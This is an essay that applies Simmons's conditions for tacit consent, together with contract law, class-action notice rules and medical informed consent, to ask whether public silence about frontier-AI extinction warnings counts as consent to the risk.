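# When silence counts as consent: the conditions for tacit consent and the case of frontier AI risk

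## What tacit consent is and the five conditions Simmons sets for it

Tacit consent is consent that a person gives by staying silent or inactive when someone has called for objections. Philosophers have argued over it since the seventeenth century, largely because of a popular theory that a state has authority only over people who consent to it. Hardly any citizens ever say that they consent, so the theory works only if most consent is tacit.

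The best-known modern attempt to work out when silence can count as consent is in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), by the American philosopher A. John Simmons. In his example, the chairman of a company board announces at the end of a meeting that the next one will be on Tuesday at 8:00, instead of at the usual Thursday time, and that attendance will be mandatory. He asks, "Any objections?" and the members say nothing.

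That silence changes the rights and obligations of the people in the room. The chairman gains a right to reschedule the meeting that he does not normally have, and the members, who had no reason to keep Tuesday free, are now obliged to turn up. Simmons holds that this consent binds them as firmly as any other, since "tacit" describes only how they gave it. Silence after a call for objections can express consent just as well as a shout of "aye" after a call for ayes and nays.

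Some of the people building frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, say openly that it could kill everyone. Many who hear this do nothing in reply. The same question arises about whether their silence counts as consent, like that of the board members.

### Consent and its forms

Simmons defines consent as giving another person a special right to act in an area where normally only the giver is free to act. The giver does this by suitably expressing an intention to do so, and takes on an obligation not to interfere when the other person uses the right. Consent in this sense differs slightly from promising. If Mr Smiley "consents" to speak at an awards dinner, he has simply promised to do something himself. Consent in the stricter sense concerns what somebody else will do, as when a person lets a friend look after their money or lets a daughter marry.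 Because its main point is to authorise, it is the right notion for cases of risk, where one party wants to do something that could hurt another.

Consent of any kind must be intentional and voluntary. Simmons notes that people can consent insincerely but not by accident. The political philosopher John Rawls had added that consent to clearly unjust institutions does not bind, because such institutions are themselves a kind of extortion. Simmons thinks this treats a metaphor as an argument. An extorted promise does not bind because of what the extortionist did to the person who made it, whereas an institution can treat some people abominably and still leave others free to accept its authority. A promise to a scoundrel still binds, unless it is a promise to help with his crimes. If Simmons is right, a company's recklessness would not by itself cancel the consent of people who had really given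 it. Whether their consent was binding would depend on how they came to agree and what they agreed to.

In a later article for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), Simmons lengthened the list of general requirements. The person must not be deceived or blamelessly ignorant of crucial facts, which is what people usually mean by informed consent. The person must also intend to consent, be competent to do so, and act voluntarily. Finally, the arrangement must be one that consent can make acceptable, which rules out an agreement to become a slave. These five requirements apply to signatures and handshakes as well as silence. They overlap with the five conditions on silence described below, but the two lists are different.

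Consent is express when a person gives it in words or by a positive act, such as signing a form or raising a hand, and tacit when a person gives it by silence or inactivity. Both are forms of actual consent, meaning that the person really gave it. The encyclopedia article uses "tacit" more broadly, to cover some actions as well as omissions, so long as they amount to a morally significant choice in a clear situation free of coercion. The narrower 1979 usage fits the AI case, where people have mostly done nothing.

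Hypothetical consent is consent that people did not give but supposedly would give under stated conditions. Simmons's encyclopedia article separates three versions, based on what fully rational people would agree to, what real people would have agreed to if pressed for an answer, and what real people would have agreed to if they had been able to answer. Only the last seems to him a genuine appeal to consent. A surgeon uses it to justify operating on an unconscious accident victim. The other two are ways of arguing that an arrangement is good, or at least acceptable, whether or not anyone consents to it. So a person who argues that the public would welcome AI development if it understood the benefits may have a good argument for AI development, but has not shown that the public consented to anything.

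### An act, not an attitude

People also use "consent" for an attitude of approval. In this sense, someone who votes for a candidate "consents" to her holding office, and a contented citizen "consents" to the constitution. Simmons thinks this usage has done a great deal of damage, because an attitude of approval creates no rights or obligations. An act performed on a particular occasion creates them, and once a person has performed it he has consented, whatever he feels about it then or later.

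Simmons makes the point in reply to an old argument, which he traces to David Hume. It holds that living in a country cannot amount to consent, because spies, gangsters and revolutionaries live there too, and it would be ludicrous to suppose that they consent to the government they are working against. Simmons agrees with the conclusion, as things stand, but thinks the argument is irrelevant. It does sound odd to say that a gangster consents to the government, but it would sound just as odd if he had sworn an oath of allegiance last week, and then he would certainly have consented. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, an online summary of the 1976 article from which the chapter grew, gives a more everyday example. A person who disapproves of a proposal but keeps quiet because it is embarrassing to be the only one against it has still consented.

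The distinction between an attitude of approval and an act of consent complicates any judgement about what the public has accepted about AI. An enthusiast who would happily approve every new model has not consented if the occasion to do so never arose, while a person who is privately horrified but kept quiet when properly asked may have given consent that counts. Opinion polls measure attitudes, so no poll result, favourable or hostile, can show that people have performed the act of consenting.

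### The five conditions

Silence usually means nothing in particular. People are silent because they are asleep, or bored, or thinking about lunch. Simmons therefore asks what has to be true of a situation before silence in it becomes a sign of consent, and his answer, in his order, is this:

1. It must be "perfectly clear that consent is appropriate", and the person must be aware of this.
2. There must be "a definite period of reasonable duration" in which someone invites objections or objections are plainly in order, and the person must know the accepted way of making one.
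3. The point after which objections come too late must be obvious, or someone must make it clear to the person.
4. The accepted way of objecting must be "reasonable and reasonably easily performed".
5. Objecting must not have consequences "extremely detrimental to the potential consentor", that is, to the person whose consent is in question.

Conditions 1 to 3 concern communication. If a person did not know what was going on (perhaps because he dozed off in a board meeting), did not know how to object, or misjudged how long he had to decide, his silence may result from a breakdown in communication and cannot be taken as an answer. Conditions 4 and 5 concern freedom. A person may understand the question and still stay silent because he is unable to object or because objecting would ruin him, as when a board lets members object only by doing a back handspring or by cutting off an arm at the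 elbow.

Simmons thinks conditions 1 to 3 are enough in most circumstances. He added the two about freedom with politics in mind, where objecting can be hard and dangerous. He expects people to accept that objecting must be reasonably easy, but expects some to dispute that it must not harm the objector too much. A critic might say that someone who keeps quiet out of fear has still consented, but that this consent is not binding. Simmons admits that he has no real way to decide between calling coerced consent "genuine but nonbinding" and denying that it is consent, and that ordinary language favours neither. He chooses the second description to stress that consent is a free choice. Which description he uses makes little difference here, since the frightened person has no obligation on either.

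Simmons acknowledges that none of the five conditions has a sharp boundary. For example, it is unclear how long a reasonable period is, or how bad the consequences of objecting must be before silence stops counting as consent. He says that board members' silence still counts if they are merely nervous about speaking to the chairman, or worry that he will not give them a lift to the station afterwards. He allows one exception to the conditions, which is that they do not matter if the person somehow confirms that the silence was meant as consent, though people rarely ask for or give such confirmation.

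Anyone who infers consent from silence has to show that all five conditions hold, along with the general requirements for consent of any kind. Showing that any one of these clearly fails is enough to reject the inference.

### Locke's traveller

John Locke, who did most to make tacit consent famous, used the term for something else. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he wanted to show that everyone living under a government had consented to it, and he found that consent in ordinary conduct. In a passage quoted in class notes from Pomona College, he says that anyone who has possessions in a country, or enjoys any part of it, thereby gives tacit consent to obey its laws for as long as the enjoyment lasts. His examples include owning land, "a lodging only for a week" and "barely travelling freely on the highway", and he concludes that simply being within the territory is enough.

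The problem is that travellers on a highway are trying to get somewhere, and few of them suppose that they are expressing anything. The Pomona College notes ask how, on Locke's view, a person could withhold consent, and whether they would have to stop going to the grocery store. Nobody has asked the travellers whether they consent, and if people have no reasonable alternative to the conduct, it is hard to see how it could count as an answer.

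Simmons accepts that driving down a road could be a way of consenting, as nearly any act could be given the right background and conventions. He objects that Locke treats these acts as consent always and necessarily, whatever the traveller has in mind. He calls the idea that people can bind themselves by consent without intending to "a patent absurdity". Consent theory is attractive because it protects people from owing allegiance unknowingly or against their will, and it loses that protection if consent doesn't have to be intentional.

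Simmons suggests that Locke had found acts that only "imply" consent. A real act of consent always involves a sign of consent, which is behaviour that, given the context and the conventions, expresses an intention to consent. Simmons distinguishes three ways in which other acts may imply consent. First, an act may reveal a frame of mind, so that observers conclude that the person would have consented if asked. Second, it may commit the person rationally, because it would be pointless or stupid for anyone not prepared to consent. His example is lecturing people at length on what an idiot a man would be not to accept the government. Third, it may bind the person morally to do just what consent would have bound him to do. For example, it would be wrong for a player who joins a game of baseball to ignore the umpire's decisions, even though he has not agreed, in words or by silence, to abide by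 them.

Locke's traveller belongs, if anywhere, with the baseball player. He benefits from the roads, the police, the courts and the army, and it may well be wrong for him to refuse to obey the laws that make them possible. But it would be wrong because it is unfair or ungrateful, not because he consented to obey. The Pomona College notes, which are more sympathetic to Locke than Simmons is, reach much the same conclusion, that the objection to people who use the roads without paying for them or following the traffic rules is most naturally described as unfairness.

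The difference between consent and fairness matters, even though the traveller has an obligation to obey on either account, because the two kinds of obligation need different evidence. To show that someone consented, one has to find the occasion on which they did so and check it against the conditions. To show that they owe something in fairness, one has to look at what they received, whether they took it willingly, and what others gave up to provide it. Evidence that they enjoyed a benefit is relevant only to fairness.

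Simmons argues that few citizens have tacitly consented to their governments because they are hardly ever given an occasion to do so, as people at a meeting are when the chair asks for objections. John Plamenatz, among others, had pointed to elections, holding that anyone who takes part in a free one consents to the authority of the winner. Simmons replies that the average voter registers and votes with little sense of taking part in anything momentous and with no intention of consenting. In Plato's *Crito*, the Laws of Athens claim that the city did give its citizens a choice. Any Athenian who came of age and disliked the city's arrangements could leave with all his property, and one who stayed had thereby agreed to obey. Simmons allows that a formal choice of this sort could satisfy the three conditions on communication, but he doubts that it could satisfy the two on freedom, because emigrants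 cannot take their home, family and friends with them. He concludes that consent binds only "the smallest minority of citizens" in most modern states. Much of the rest of his book is about whether the others have duties to their governments on some other ground.

### The maxim

Lawyers reached a version of the same idea long before political philosophers did. The Latin maxim *qui tacet consentire videtur* means "he who is silent appears to consent". The jurist Dino da Mugello generalised it from precedents in the *Digest*, the emperor Justinian's compilation of Roman law, and it appears among the rules at the end of the *Liber Sextus*, the book of church law that Pope Boniface VIII issued in 1298. From there it passed into civil law and English law. In the Roman texts, the jurist Paulus is much more guarded, writing that a person who is silent does not thereby admit anything, though he does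 not deny it either.

Thomas More made the most famous use of the maxim at his trial in 1535. Henry VIII's prosecutors charged him with maliciously keeping silent about the king's claim to be head of the English church. More answered that the law reads silence as consent, so his silence, if it meant anything, confirmed the king's title. The charge failed, and the court convicted him on other grounds. His answer was good legally, but it did not reflect his actual opinion, which everyone present knew.

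People who quote the maxim against the silent tend to leave off its second half, *ubi loqui debuit ac potuit* ("where he ought to have spoken and was able to"). Being able to speak corresponds fairly well to Simmons's conditions that objecting be reasonably easy and not do the objector too much harm, and perhaps also to his condition that the person know how to object. "Ought to have spoken" is harder to match to a condition. Simmons requires only that the situation clearly call for consent or objection, while the maxim requires a duty to speak, and a person can be in a position to object without having that duty. The difference hardly matters in the boardroom, where directors who dislike a proposal are supposed to say so, but among strangers it may decide whether silence counts as consent.

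### The claim about AI

For frontier AI, the claim to test is that people who hear developers warn of catastrophe and do not object have accepted the risk.

AP's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that in 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4. He did not say how bad that is, and the phrase could cover outcomes well short of extinction. Evan Hubinger works at Anthropic on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes him as saying in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans and that he puts the chance above 10% within the next decade. Both figures are personal judgements, not derived from any measurement. That may not matter much for the claim about consent, because even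 a vague or mistaken warning can give its hearers something to object to.

Some hearers have objected. AP reported that in November 2026 four American nonprofit organisations asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI from developing or deploying new models. The Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* carried a statement by Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, one of the four, that the public should not "simply stand by and tolerate" the executives' risk-taking. These organisations have openly dissented, so the claim of tacit consent concerns everyone else.

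A short search found no one who asserts it in these terms. The journalist Sigal Samuel (2024), in *Objection 1*, reports the nearest claim, that the popularity of chatbots proves the public consents to what the major AI companies are doing. She calls this claim common but rejects it because much of the public does not know the drawbacks, and many people use technologies they would rather avoid for fear of falling behind at work. She adds that even if using a chatbot did amount to consent to that chatbot, it would not be consent to the larger project of building AI that outstrips human beings. Simmons's distinctions suggest a simpler reply. Someone who asks a chatbot for a grocery list is like Locke's traveller on the highway, and could at most have some obligation of fairness in return for the benefit. It is hard to see how that could include an obligation to put up with a risk of death.

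Denials that the public has consented are easy to find. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires*, a column from February 2026, asks when the rest of humanity consented to AI and calls for a referendum. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* complains that the companies released chatbots without permission and never asked people whether they wanted them. Both pieces oppose the view that the public has consented, even if few people will state that view openly. The claim that silence counts as consent has one advantage over Locke's claim that using the roads does, because somebody has at least told the public that something serious is going on with AI.

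The word "accepted" can mean that people have resigned themselves to the risk, as they do to the weather. That attitude gives a developer no right to do anything. The claim is interesting only if "accepted" means that people gave permission, so that those who kept quiet no longer have grounds to complain that the developers wronged them by exposing them to the danger.

Read that way, the claim presupposes that each person has a right not to have such a risk imposed on them. Simmons defines consent as giving others a right to act where only the consenting person was free to act before, and people can't give away what they never had. Many people would readily accept that they have a right not to have such risks imposed on them. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a canal bridge as it begins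 to lift and asks his passengers, a family, whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers, whereas Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked very few or perhaps none of the world's eight billion people about the risk from AI.

Häggström is nonetheless unsure that a right of individual consent fits risks of this size. Giving every person on Earth a veto would halt any project that affects large numbers of people, including the kind that made the world richer, but without a veto some people will bear the risk without having agreed to it. He would prefer collective consent through elections, with AI risk at the centre of the campaigns and an electorate that understands it, and he says that at present "we have none of this". Simmons would question the majority's authority over everyone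 else, which he says in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy seems to depend on those people having personally agreed to majority rule.

Doubting that individuals have a right to be free of the risk doesn't support the claim that their silence was consent. If they have no such right, they had nothing to waive by staying silent, and developers need a justification other than consent. If they do have the right, developers may impose the risk only on people who have waived that right, and a defender of the claim has to show that staying silent was a way of waiving it.

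## Knowing that consent is being asked for

Simmons's first condition for reading silence as consent is that the situation must make it perfectly clear that consent is appropriate, and the silent person must be aware of this. He says that the board members who kept quiet have consented to the new meeting time, assuming none of them was asleep or failed to hear.

In practice, a person can consent by silence only if she knows that she is being asked and that others will take her silence as consent. Suppose a man tells his neighbour that he would love to cut down her oak tree, and she says nothing and goes on weeding. She knows what he wants and could say no, but she has no reason to think he will treat her silence as permission, because he has only expressed a wish and hasn't asked her anything.

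Philosophers disagree about how strict this condition should be. Simmons requires the person to actually be aware that her consent is being asked for, while some of his critics would also count cases where she is to blame for not being aware. The difference could matter a great deal for AI, since many people who have not objected have not been paying attention.

### Consenting without meaning to

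Like Simmons, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg called unintentional consent an absurdity, in almost the same words. Terence Rajivan Edward, in *Unintentional Consent*, quotes Feinberg on Locke's claim that people consent to a government by living under it. Feinberg held that without a clearly presented choice and a formal convention for indicating consent, this would be an unknowing consent, "which is to say an absurdity".

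The philosopher Joseph Raz took a slightly different view in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, a set of online notes, quotes his definition. An act or omission gives consent if the person undertakes it believing that it will change someone else's "normative situation" (their rights and duties), that it will do so because she acts with that belief, and that observers will understand it this way. She need not aim to consent. Raz's example is a park with a notice saying that everyone who enters must follow certain rules. Visitors who have read the notice take on the rules, although they came only to enjoy the park.

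Stephen Puryear (2019), in *Consent by Residence*, describes a similar case from his own travels. A prominent sign at a port terminal in Barbados said that entering counted as valid consent to screening or inspection. He read it and went in, wanting only to reach the streets of Bridgetown. If an official had then searched him, he could hardly have complained that he never intended to consent. He would have had a fair complaint if there had been no sign and no other way for him to know. The case suggests that consent depends on whether the person knows what the act will mean, not on what she is trying to achieve by it.

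Simmons could accept most of this without giving up much, because the visitors to the park and the terminal all know what they are doing. Edward's counterexample goes further, with a board member who starts daydreaming well before the end of the meeting. The chairman clearly announces the new time and clearly asks for objections, but the daydreamer, who could have listened, misses all of it. Edward says it would not be extraordinary for someone to tell the daydreamer afterwards that he consented by not objecting and now has to be there. If that is right, he consented without intending to and without any of the beliefs that Raz requires.

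Edward distinguishes this from the case of a person who signs a contract without reading the small print. She intentionally agreed to a document that contains the term she missed, whereas the daydreamer made no such agreement that afternoon. Edward proposes that the daydreamer's silence counts as consent because he was responsible for it. Edward calls this the responsibility requirement, and offers it as an answer to the worry that, unless consent has to be intentional, other people could acquire claims over our time and property whenever they liked. If a member missed the announcement because the chairman mumbled it, the member's silence would not count as consent.

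Puryear reports that Simmons moved some way in this direction. In a 1993 book, Simmons considered a man who orders food in a restaurant without realising that he will have to pay. In his view, the man has committed himself to nothing if his ignorance is excusable, but he is bound if he should have known how restaurants work, even though he intended no commitment. This is hard to reconcile with the word "absurdity". It also leaves Simmons and Edward closer than their language suggests, and their remaining disagreement is about when a person should have known.

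### Testing the daydreamer

Most people will agree that the daydreamer has to turn up on Tuesday, but he might have to for some reason other than consent. A director who joins a board and then ignores its business may be like Simmons's baseball player, who has to respect the umpire's decisions although he never consented to them. The daydreamer's colleagues have also rearranged their own Tuesdays, so it would be unfair of him to excuse himself because he wasn't listening.

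We can test Edward's explanation with a case outside the boardroom. Suppose a man is daydreaming in a café when a woman at the next table clearly tells the whole room that anyone who does not object within a minute will pay for her lunch. He misses it. He was as capable of listening as the board member and just as inattentive, yet he owes her nothing, because he had no duty to listen like the one that came with the board member's seat. Inattention therefore makes people responsible for their silence, in the way Edward needs, only if someone was already entitled to their attention.

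Edward's other argument fits this better. He imagines that people joining a board must agree that if they stay silent after a clear proposal and a call for objections, they will count as consenting whatever they intended. Intentional consent can change people's rights in many ways, and he sees no reason why it could not do so in this way. There may be no good reply to that, but it gives Simmons much of what he wanted, since the daydreamer's obligation now comes from something he did knowingly, and a person who never joined anything can't be bound this way.

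The stakes also affect whether unintentional consent binds. Simmons worries that such consent would bind people to governments without their knowing it. Edward replies that it might be enough for small matters and still never create a duty to obey a government. He points out that consent already fails to bind in some cases, as when a child agrees to hard labour. This is a reasonable answer, but it limits what we can conclude from the daydreamer. If a lapse of attention can't commit someone to obeying a government, surely it can't commit them to accepting a chance of being killed. A surgeon who noticed that her patient had been gazing out of the window while she explained the risks would not treat his silence as consent to the operation.

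Michael Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, suggests treating tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that the person actually consented, which that person can rebut. The chairman could then assume that every silent member had agreed, but the daydreamer would presumably not be bound if he could show that he heard nothing. On this view, silence is evidence of consent, and it is only as strong as the grounds for thinking that the silent person heard the question.

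### Silence in the law of contract

Courts have long had to decide what it means when one party to a supposed contract said nothing. The usual English example is *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862). Paul Felthouse wanted to buy a horse from his nephew John, but they had misunderstood each other over whether the price was £30 or 30 guineas. The uncle wrote offering to split the difference, and added that if he heard no more he would consider the horse his. The nephew did not reply, but he told Bindley, the auctioneer selling his farm stock, to keep the horse out of the sale. Bindley sold it by mistake. The uncle sued Bindley and lost, because the horse had never become his. Mr Justice Willes said that the uncle had no right to bind his nephew to a sale unless the nephew wrote back to refuse.

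The nephew knew that his uncle had made an offer and how his uncle would read his silence, and he seems to have wanted the sale. Unlike the daydreamer, he had the intention, but the court still found no acceptance because people cannot force others to answer by announcing that silence means yes. If the man at the fence says that he will cut down the oak on Saturday unless he hears from his neighbour, she may go on weeding without consenting. Simmons's requirement that consent be "appropriate" may be meant to cover this, though he says little about what makes it so.

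The same general rule applies in international trade. Article 18 of the UN convention on contracts for the sale of goods (1980) provides that silence or inactivity "does not in itself amount to acceptance". The words "in itself" allow for cases in which the parties' earlier dealings have given silence a meaning.

American lawyers have a tidier list of exceptions in section 69 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Silence is acceptance when:

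- a person takes the benefit of services that she had a reasonable chance to reject, with reason to know that the other side expected payment;
- the person making the offer has said, or given reason to understand, that silence will do, and the silent person intends to accept;
- previous dealings, or something else about the situation, make it reasonable to expect the person to speak up if she does not want to accept.

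Simmons would be comfortable with the second exception, which requires that the person understand the question and intend to accept. The other two are closer to Edward, as they can bind someone who never meant to agree. In *Hobbs v Massasoit Whip Co.* (1893), a man sent a whip manufacturer a batch of eelskins. The company had accepted and paid for earlier batches, but this time it kept the skins for months and said nothing. The Massachusetts court made it pay. Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote the opinion, held that conduct which signifies assent is assent in law, "whatever may have been the actual state of mind of the party".

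American contract law recognises something like unintentional consent, but it relies on a history between the parties or on a benefit that one of them took. Strangers get more protection. Since 1970, federal law has let Americans treat unordered goods that arrive in the post as gifts, even if a letter in the parcel says that silence will count as agreement to pay.

### Class-action notices

American courts sometimes bind people who stayed silent about a lawsuit they did not bring, but they insist on asking those people first. In a class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. When the suit is for money, the procedure is usually opt-out, so the other members are included unless they ask to be left out, and the result binds those who did nothing.

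The Supreme Court set out what this requires in *Phillips Petroleum Co. v. Shutts* (1985). Some owners of natural gas rights had sued the company in Kansas for interest on late royalty payments, on behalf of about 33,000 owners. Most of the 33,000 had no connection to Kansas, and their claims averaged about $100. Phillips argued that the Kansas court could not bind people from other states who had not actively agreed to take part. The Court held that it could, provided that they received the best practicable notice, reasonably calculated to reach them and describing the case and their rights in it. They also needed a chance to take part, a form they could return to opt out, and adequate representation by the people suing on their behalf.

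In *Shutts* the notice went out by first-class mail. About 3,400 people opted out by returning the form. Another 1,500 letters could not be delivered, and the Kansas court left those people out of the class, since they could not have opted out without receiving the notice.

We don't know how many of the others read their letters. The opt-out rate in *Shutts*, about one in ten, was unusually high. Theodore Eisenberg and Geoffrey Miller found in a 2004 study of reported class actions that, on average, fewer than 1% of members opt out. The Federal Trade Commission found in 2019 that in consumer settlements where people had to file a claim to be paid, a median of 9% did so. Some of the rest must have read the notice and decided that the sum was not worth the bother, but it is hard to believe that most did.

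Class actions therefore bind many people who are at least as inattentive as Edward's daydreamer and have no particular duty to open their post. Judges tolerate this because few people would sue over $100 on their own, and because a judge must find any settlement fair before it binds the class. These reasons have little to do with consent, but they partly make up for the weakness of silence as a sign of it. Even so, the procedure depends on a letter that tells people what is happening and what will happen if they do nothing.

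### What developers have told the public, and what they have asked

Daily Maverick quotes Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, as saying that the leaders of the top AI companies believe there is a 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity and are willing to take the bet. He asks whether they consulted the other eight billion of us, and whether those people have any idea that the leaders think this. The 20% figure is his account of what other people think, so it should be treated with caution. But his two questions are separate, and the answer to one could be yes while the other is no.

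In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic issued the warning in that headline and urged a global pause on development. Both the statement and the warning were addressed to the world at large and called for action, but neither included any notice that silence would count as permission to carry on. It would be odd to read silence about the proposed pause as permission for the development that Anthropic was asking everyone to stop.

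The same is true of warnings to governments. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, spoke to the UN Security Council in July 2023. In *AI Safety and Corporate Power* (Clark, 2023), he introduces the text of the speech by saying that he hoped to impress on people two central issues, the safety challenges of the technology and the political power that comes with developing it. He was informing his listeners rather than asking for their consent, so even a government that listened carefully could not have consented for its citizens by staying silent.

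A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing how it tested the model and what dangers it found. Careful readers learn far more from it than from a speech, but few members of the public are likely to open a technical document that can run to more than a hundred pages. The company has usually already decided to release the model by the time the card appears, so even someone who reads all of it is being told about a decision, not asked to consent to it.

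Safety frameworks, in which a company sets out how much danger it will tolerate and what precautions it will take, come closest to containing the right question, because somebody has to decide whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. Publishing the framework lets outsiders see how the decision is made but gives them no part in it.

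Several people in the industry seem to accept that the public should have a role. According to press reports, Clark has asked how much permission AI developers need from society before they change it permanently. The question assumes that they may need some, but asking it is different from asking for permission. Clark also told the journalist Derek Thompson that "a much larger societal conversation" about governing the technology will be needed, which suggests he thinks it has not happened yet. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future". Ten years earlier he had talked of letting large parts of the world elect representatives to a new governance board, a pledge that Truthdig quotes to criticize him. Such an election would at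 least have put a question to voters. Developers have since consulted some members of the public about how chatbots should behave, which is a much smaller matter than whether to risk catastrophe.

People may not even recognize some of the warnings as warnings. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted in August, Dario Amodei of Anthropic blames the public's negative view of AI on a crisis of trust, and says that ordinary people always suspect companies, governments and the tech industry of finding new ways to cheat them. People who hear a company talk of danger with that suspicion will not think it is asking for their permission.

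### Whether a weaker standard helps

Edward's standard is the most promising one for somebody who wants to say that the public has consented, because it does not require showing that people noticed they were being asked. But the daydreamer was in the room when the chairman put the question, and would have heard it, as his colleagues did, if he had been listening. In the case of AI, even the people who read the system cards and followed every speech did not hear a question. Nobody had asked one, so the public cannot be responsible for missing it.

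A defender of the claim could reply that people should have worked it out for themselves. The political philosopher Harry Beran took a similar position on citizenship. According to Puryear, Beran argued that educated adults know that they accept membership of a state by staying in it when they come of age, and that members of a rule-governed association have to obey its rules. If they never connect the two, their ignorance may be negligent. Simmons thought it ridiculous to call this negligence, because ordinary people do not behave as if they believed that coming of age made them members of anything. Puryear grants that Beran's argument falls short as it stands, but tries to repair it by arguing that people understand that they submit to another country's laws when they travel there, so they ought to see that staying at home is consent as well.

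The equivalent argument for AI would be that everyone knows companies in a market economy do what the law allows until somebody stops them, so people who do nothing should realise that developers will take their silence as permission to continue. The first part of this is true, and many people probably do expect developers to carry on unless someone objects. But expecting developers to continue doesn't make silence a way of permitting it. A woman who leaves her bicycle unlocked may know that someone is likely to take it, but she has not given it to the thief. Similarly, Puryear's traveller can know that the police will enforce the local laws against him without supposing that he has authorised them to do so.

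A developer could announce that it will treat everyone who does not object as having accepted the risk. The public would then know what its silence was supposed to mean, as Felthouse's nephew did. But like his uncle, the developer would be announcing terms to people who had no duty to reply. A government or an international body might have a better claim to an answer, at least from its own citizens, though Steven Boykey Sidley, who called in Daily Maverick for a referendum on AI, admits that he has "no idea what you would even ask on the ballot paper".

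## Knowing what is at stake when experts disagree

A person can know that someone is asking for her consent without knowing what she would be agreeing to. Simmons's five conditions cover how consent is requested, how much time she has to object, how easy objecting is, and what consequences it has. They don't cover her knowledge of the proposal itself, because he assumes that silence must also meet the requirements for any kind of consent. One requirement on his later list is that nobody has deceived her and she is not blamelessly ignorant of crucial facts.

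In his boardroom this hardly matters, since everyone knows what a Tuesday meeting involves. But suppose the only room free on Tuesday has a cracked ceiling, and a surveyor has told the chairman there is a one in ten chance it will collapse during the meeting. The chairman keeps this to himself. He announces the new time, asks for objections and gives everyone a fair chance to speak, and nobody objects. All five conditions hold, but the members have agreed only to meet on Tuesday, not to sit under that ceiling, so anyone it injures can complain.

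The same would be true of frontier AI if a developer or government one day properly asked people whether they accept the risk. Their silence could permit the risk only if they had a fair idea of what it was. That is hard to arrange, because the people who know most about the risk disagree about it.

### What people need to know

Most of the law on informed consent comes from medicine. In 1959 a surgeon in Washington, William Spence, operated on the back of a 19-year-old clerk, Jerry Canterbury, without telling him that such operations carried about a 1% risk of paralysis. A day later Canterbury fell out of his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972) an appeals court held that a doctor must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think significant in deciding whether to go ahead. It ordered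 a new trial because a 1% risk of paralysis was large enough for a jury to consider.

American rules for research on human subjects also require researchers to describe the foreseeable risks and benefits and any alternative treatments. Where relevant, researchers must warn that the treatment may carry risks that nobody can yet foresee. Together, these standards mean that a person should know what the harm is, how likely it is, what the alternatives are, and how certain those answers are.

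The worst harm from frontier AI, the death of everyone, is easy to describe. The alternatives are also fairly easy to explain, as long as nobody reduces them to a choice between AI and no AI. For example, companies could develop the technology more slowly or under closer supervision. The likelihood of the harm and the uncertainty about it are much harder to explain.

### Emergency research

Some medical trials have to enrol people who cannot consent, such as patients who arrive unconscious after a car crash. Since 1996 a federal regulation, 21 CFR 50.24, has let American researchers do this under strict conditions. The patient's life must be in danger, the available treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the trial must offer the patient some prospect of direct benefit. An ethics board has to approve the trial. If there is time, the researchers must try to reach a relative and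 ask whether he or she objects. Before the trial starts, they must also consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and publicly disclose their plans, including the risks.

In a trial of this kind in the mid-2000s, ambulance crews in several American cities gave some badly injured patients PolyHeme, an experimental blood substitute, instead of salt water. The researchers advertised the trial locally and offered bracelets that people could wear to opt out. About 13% of the patients assigned to PolyHeme died within 30 days, against about 10% of the others, a difference that could have been due to chance.

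Researchers who have surveyed residents after publicity of this kind have generally found that most had not heard of the trial. People seldom study notices about accidents they don't expect to have. A resident without a bracelet might have decided to take the risk, but it is far more likely that she knew nothing about it.

The regulation's title describes it as an exception from the requirement of informed consent, so it does not treat the residents' silence as consent. Enrolling the patient is justified because she is already in danger and cannot speak, the treatment may help her, and an independent board has checked the plan. The public disclosure is an extra protection.

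Developers who warn the public about AI have done something like the disclosure, but without the consultation or the independent board. The main excuse for going ahead without consent is that the patient is unconscious, and developers can't use it because most of the people AI might kill could answer if asked.

### What the public knows

Nearly everyone in rich countries has heard of AI. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, 95% said they had heard or read at least a little about it, and about half of all respondents had heard a lot. Across 25 countries Pew surveyed the same year, typically about one adult in seven had heard nothing.

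Many people have also thought about the worst outcome. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. In the survey, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% said it was somewhat or very likely to become so advanced that humans could no longer control it.

These answers show that the idea is familiar, but they record what the respondents themselves expect. A person could think it "somewhat likely" that AI will destroy humanity because of a film she saw as a teenager, without knowing that people who build AI think so too, or that some of them have estimated the probability. For consent, knowing what those people think matters more. A surgeon must still tell a patient what surgeons know about the dangers of an operation, even if she already suspects that operations are dangerous.

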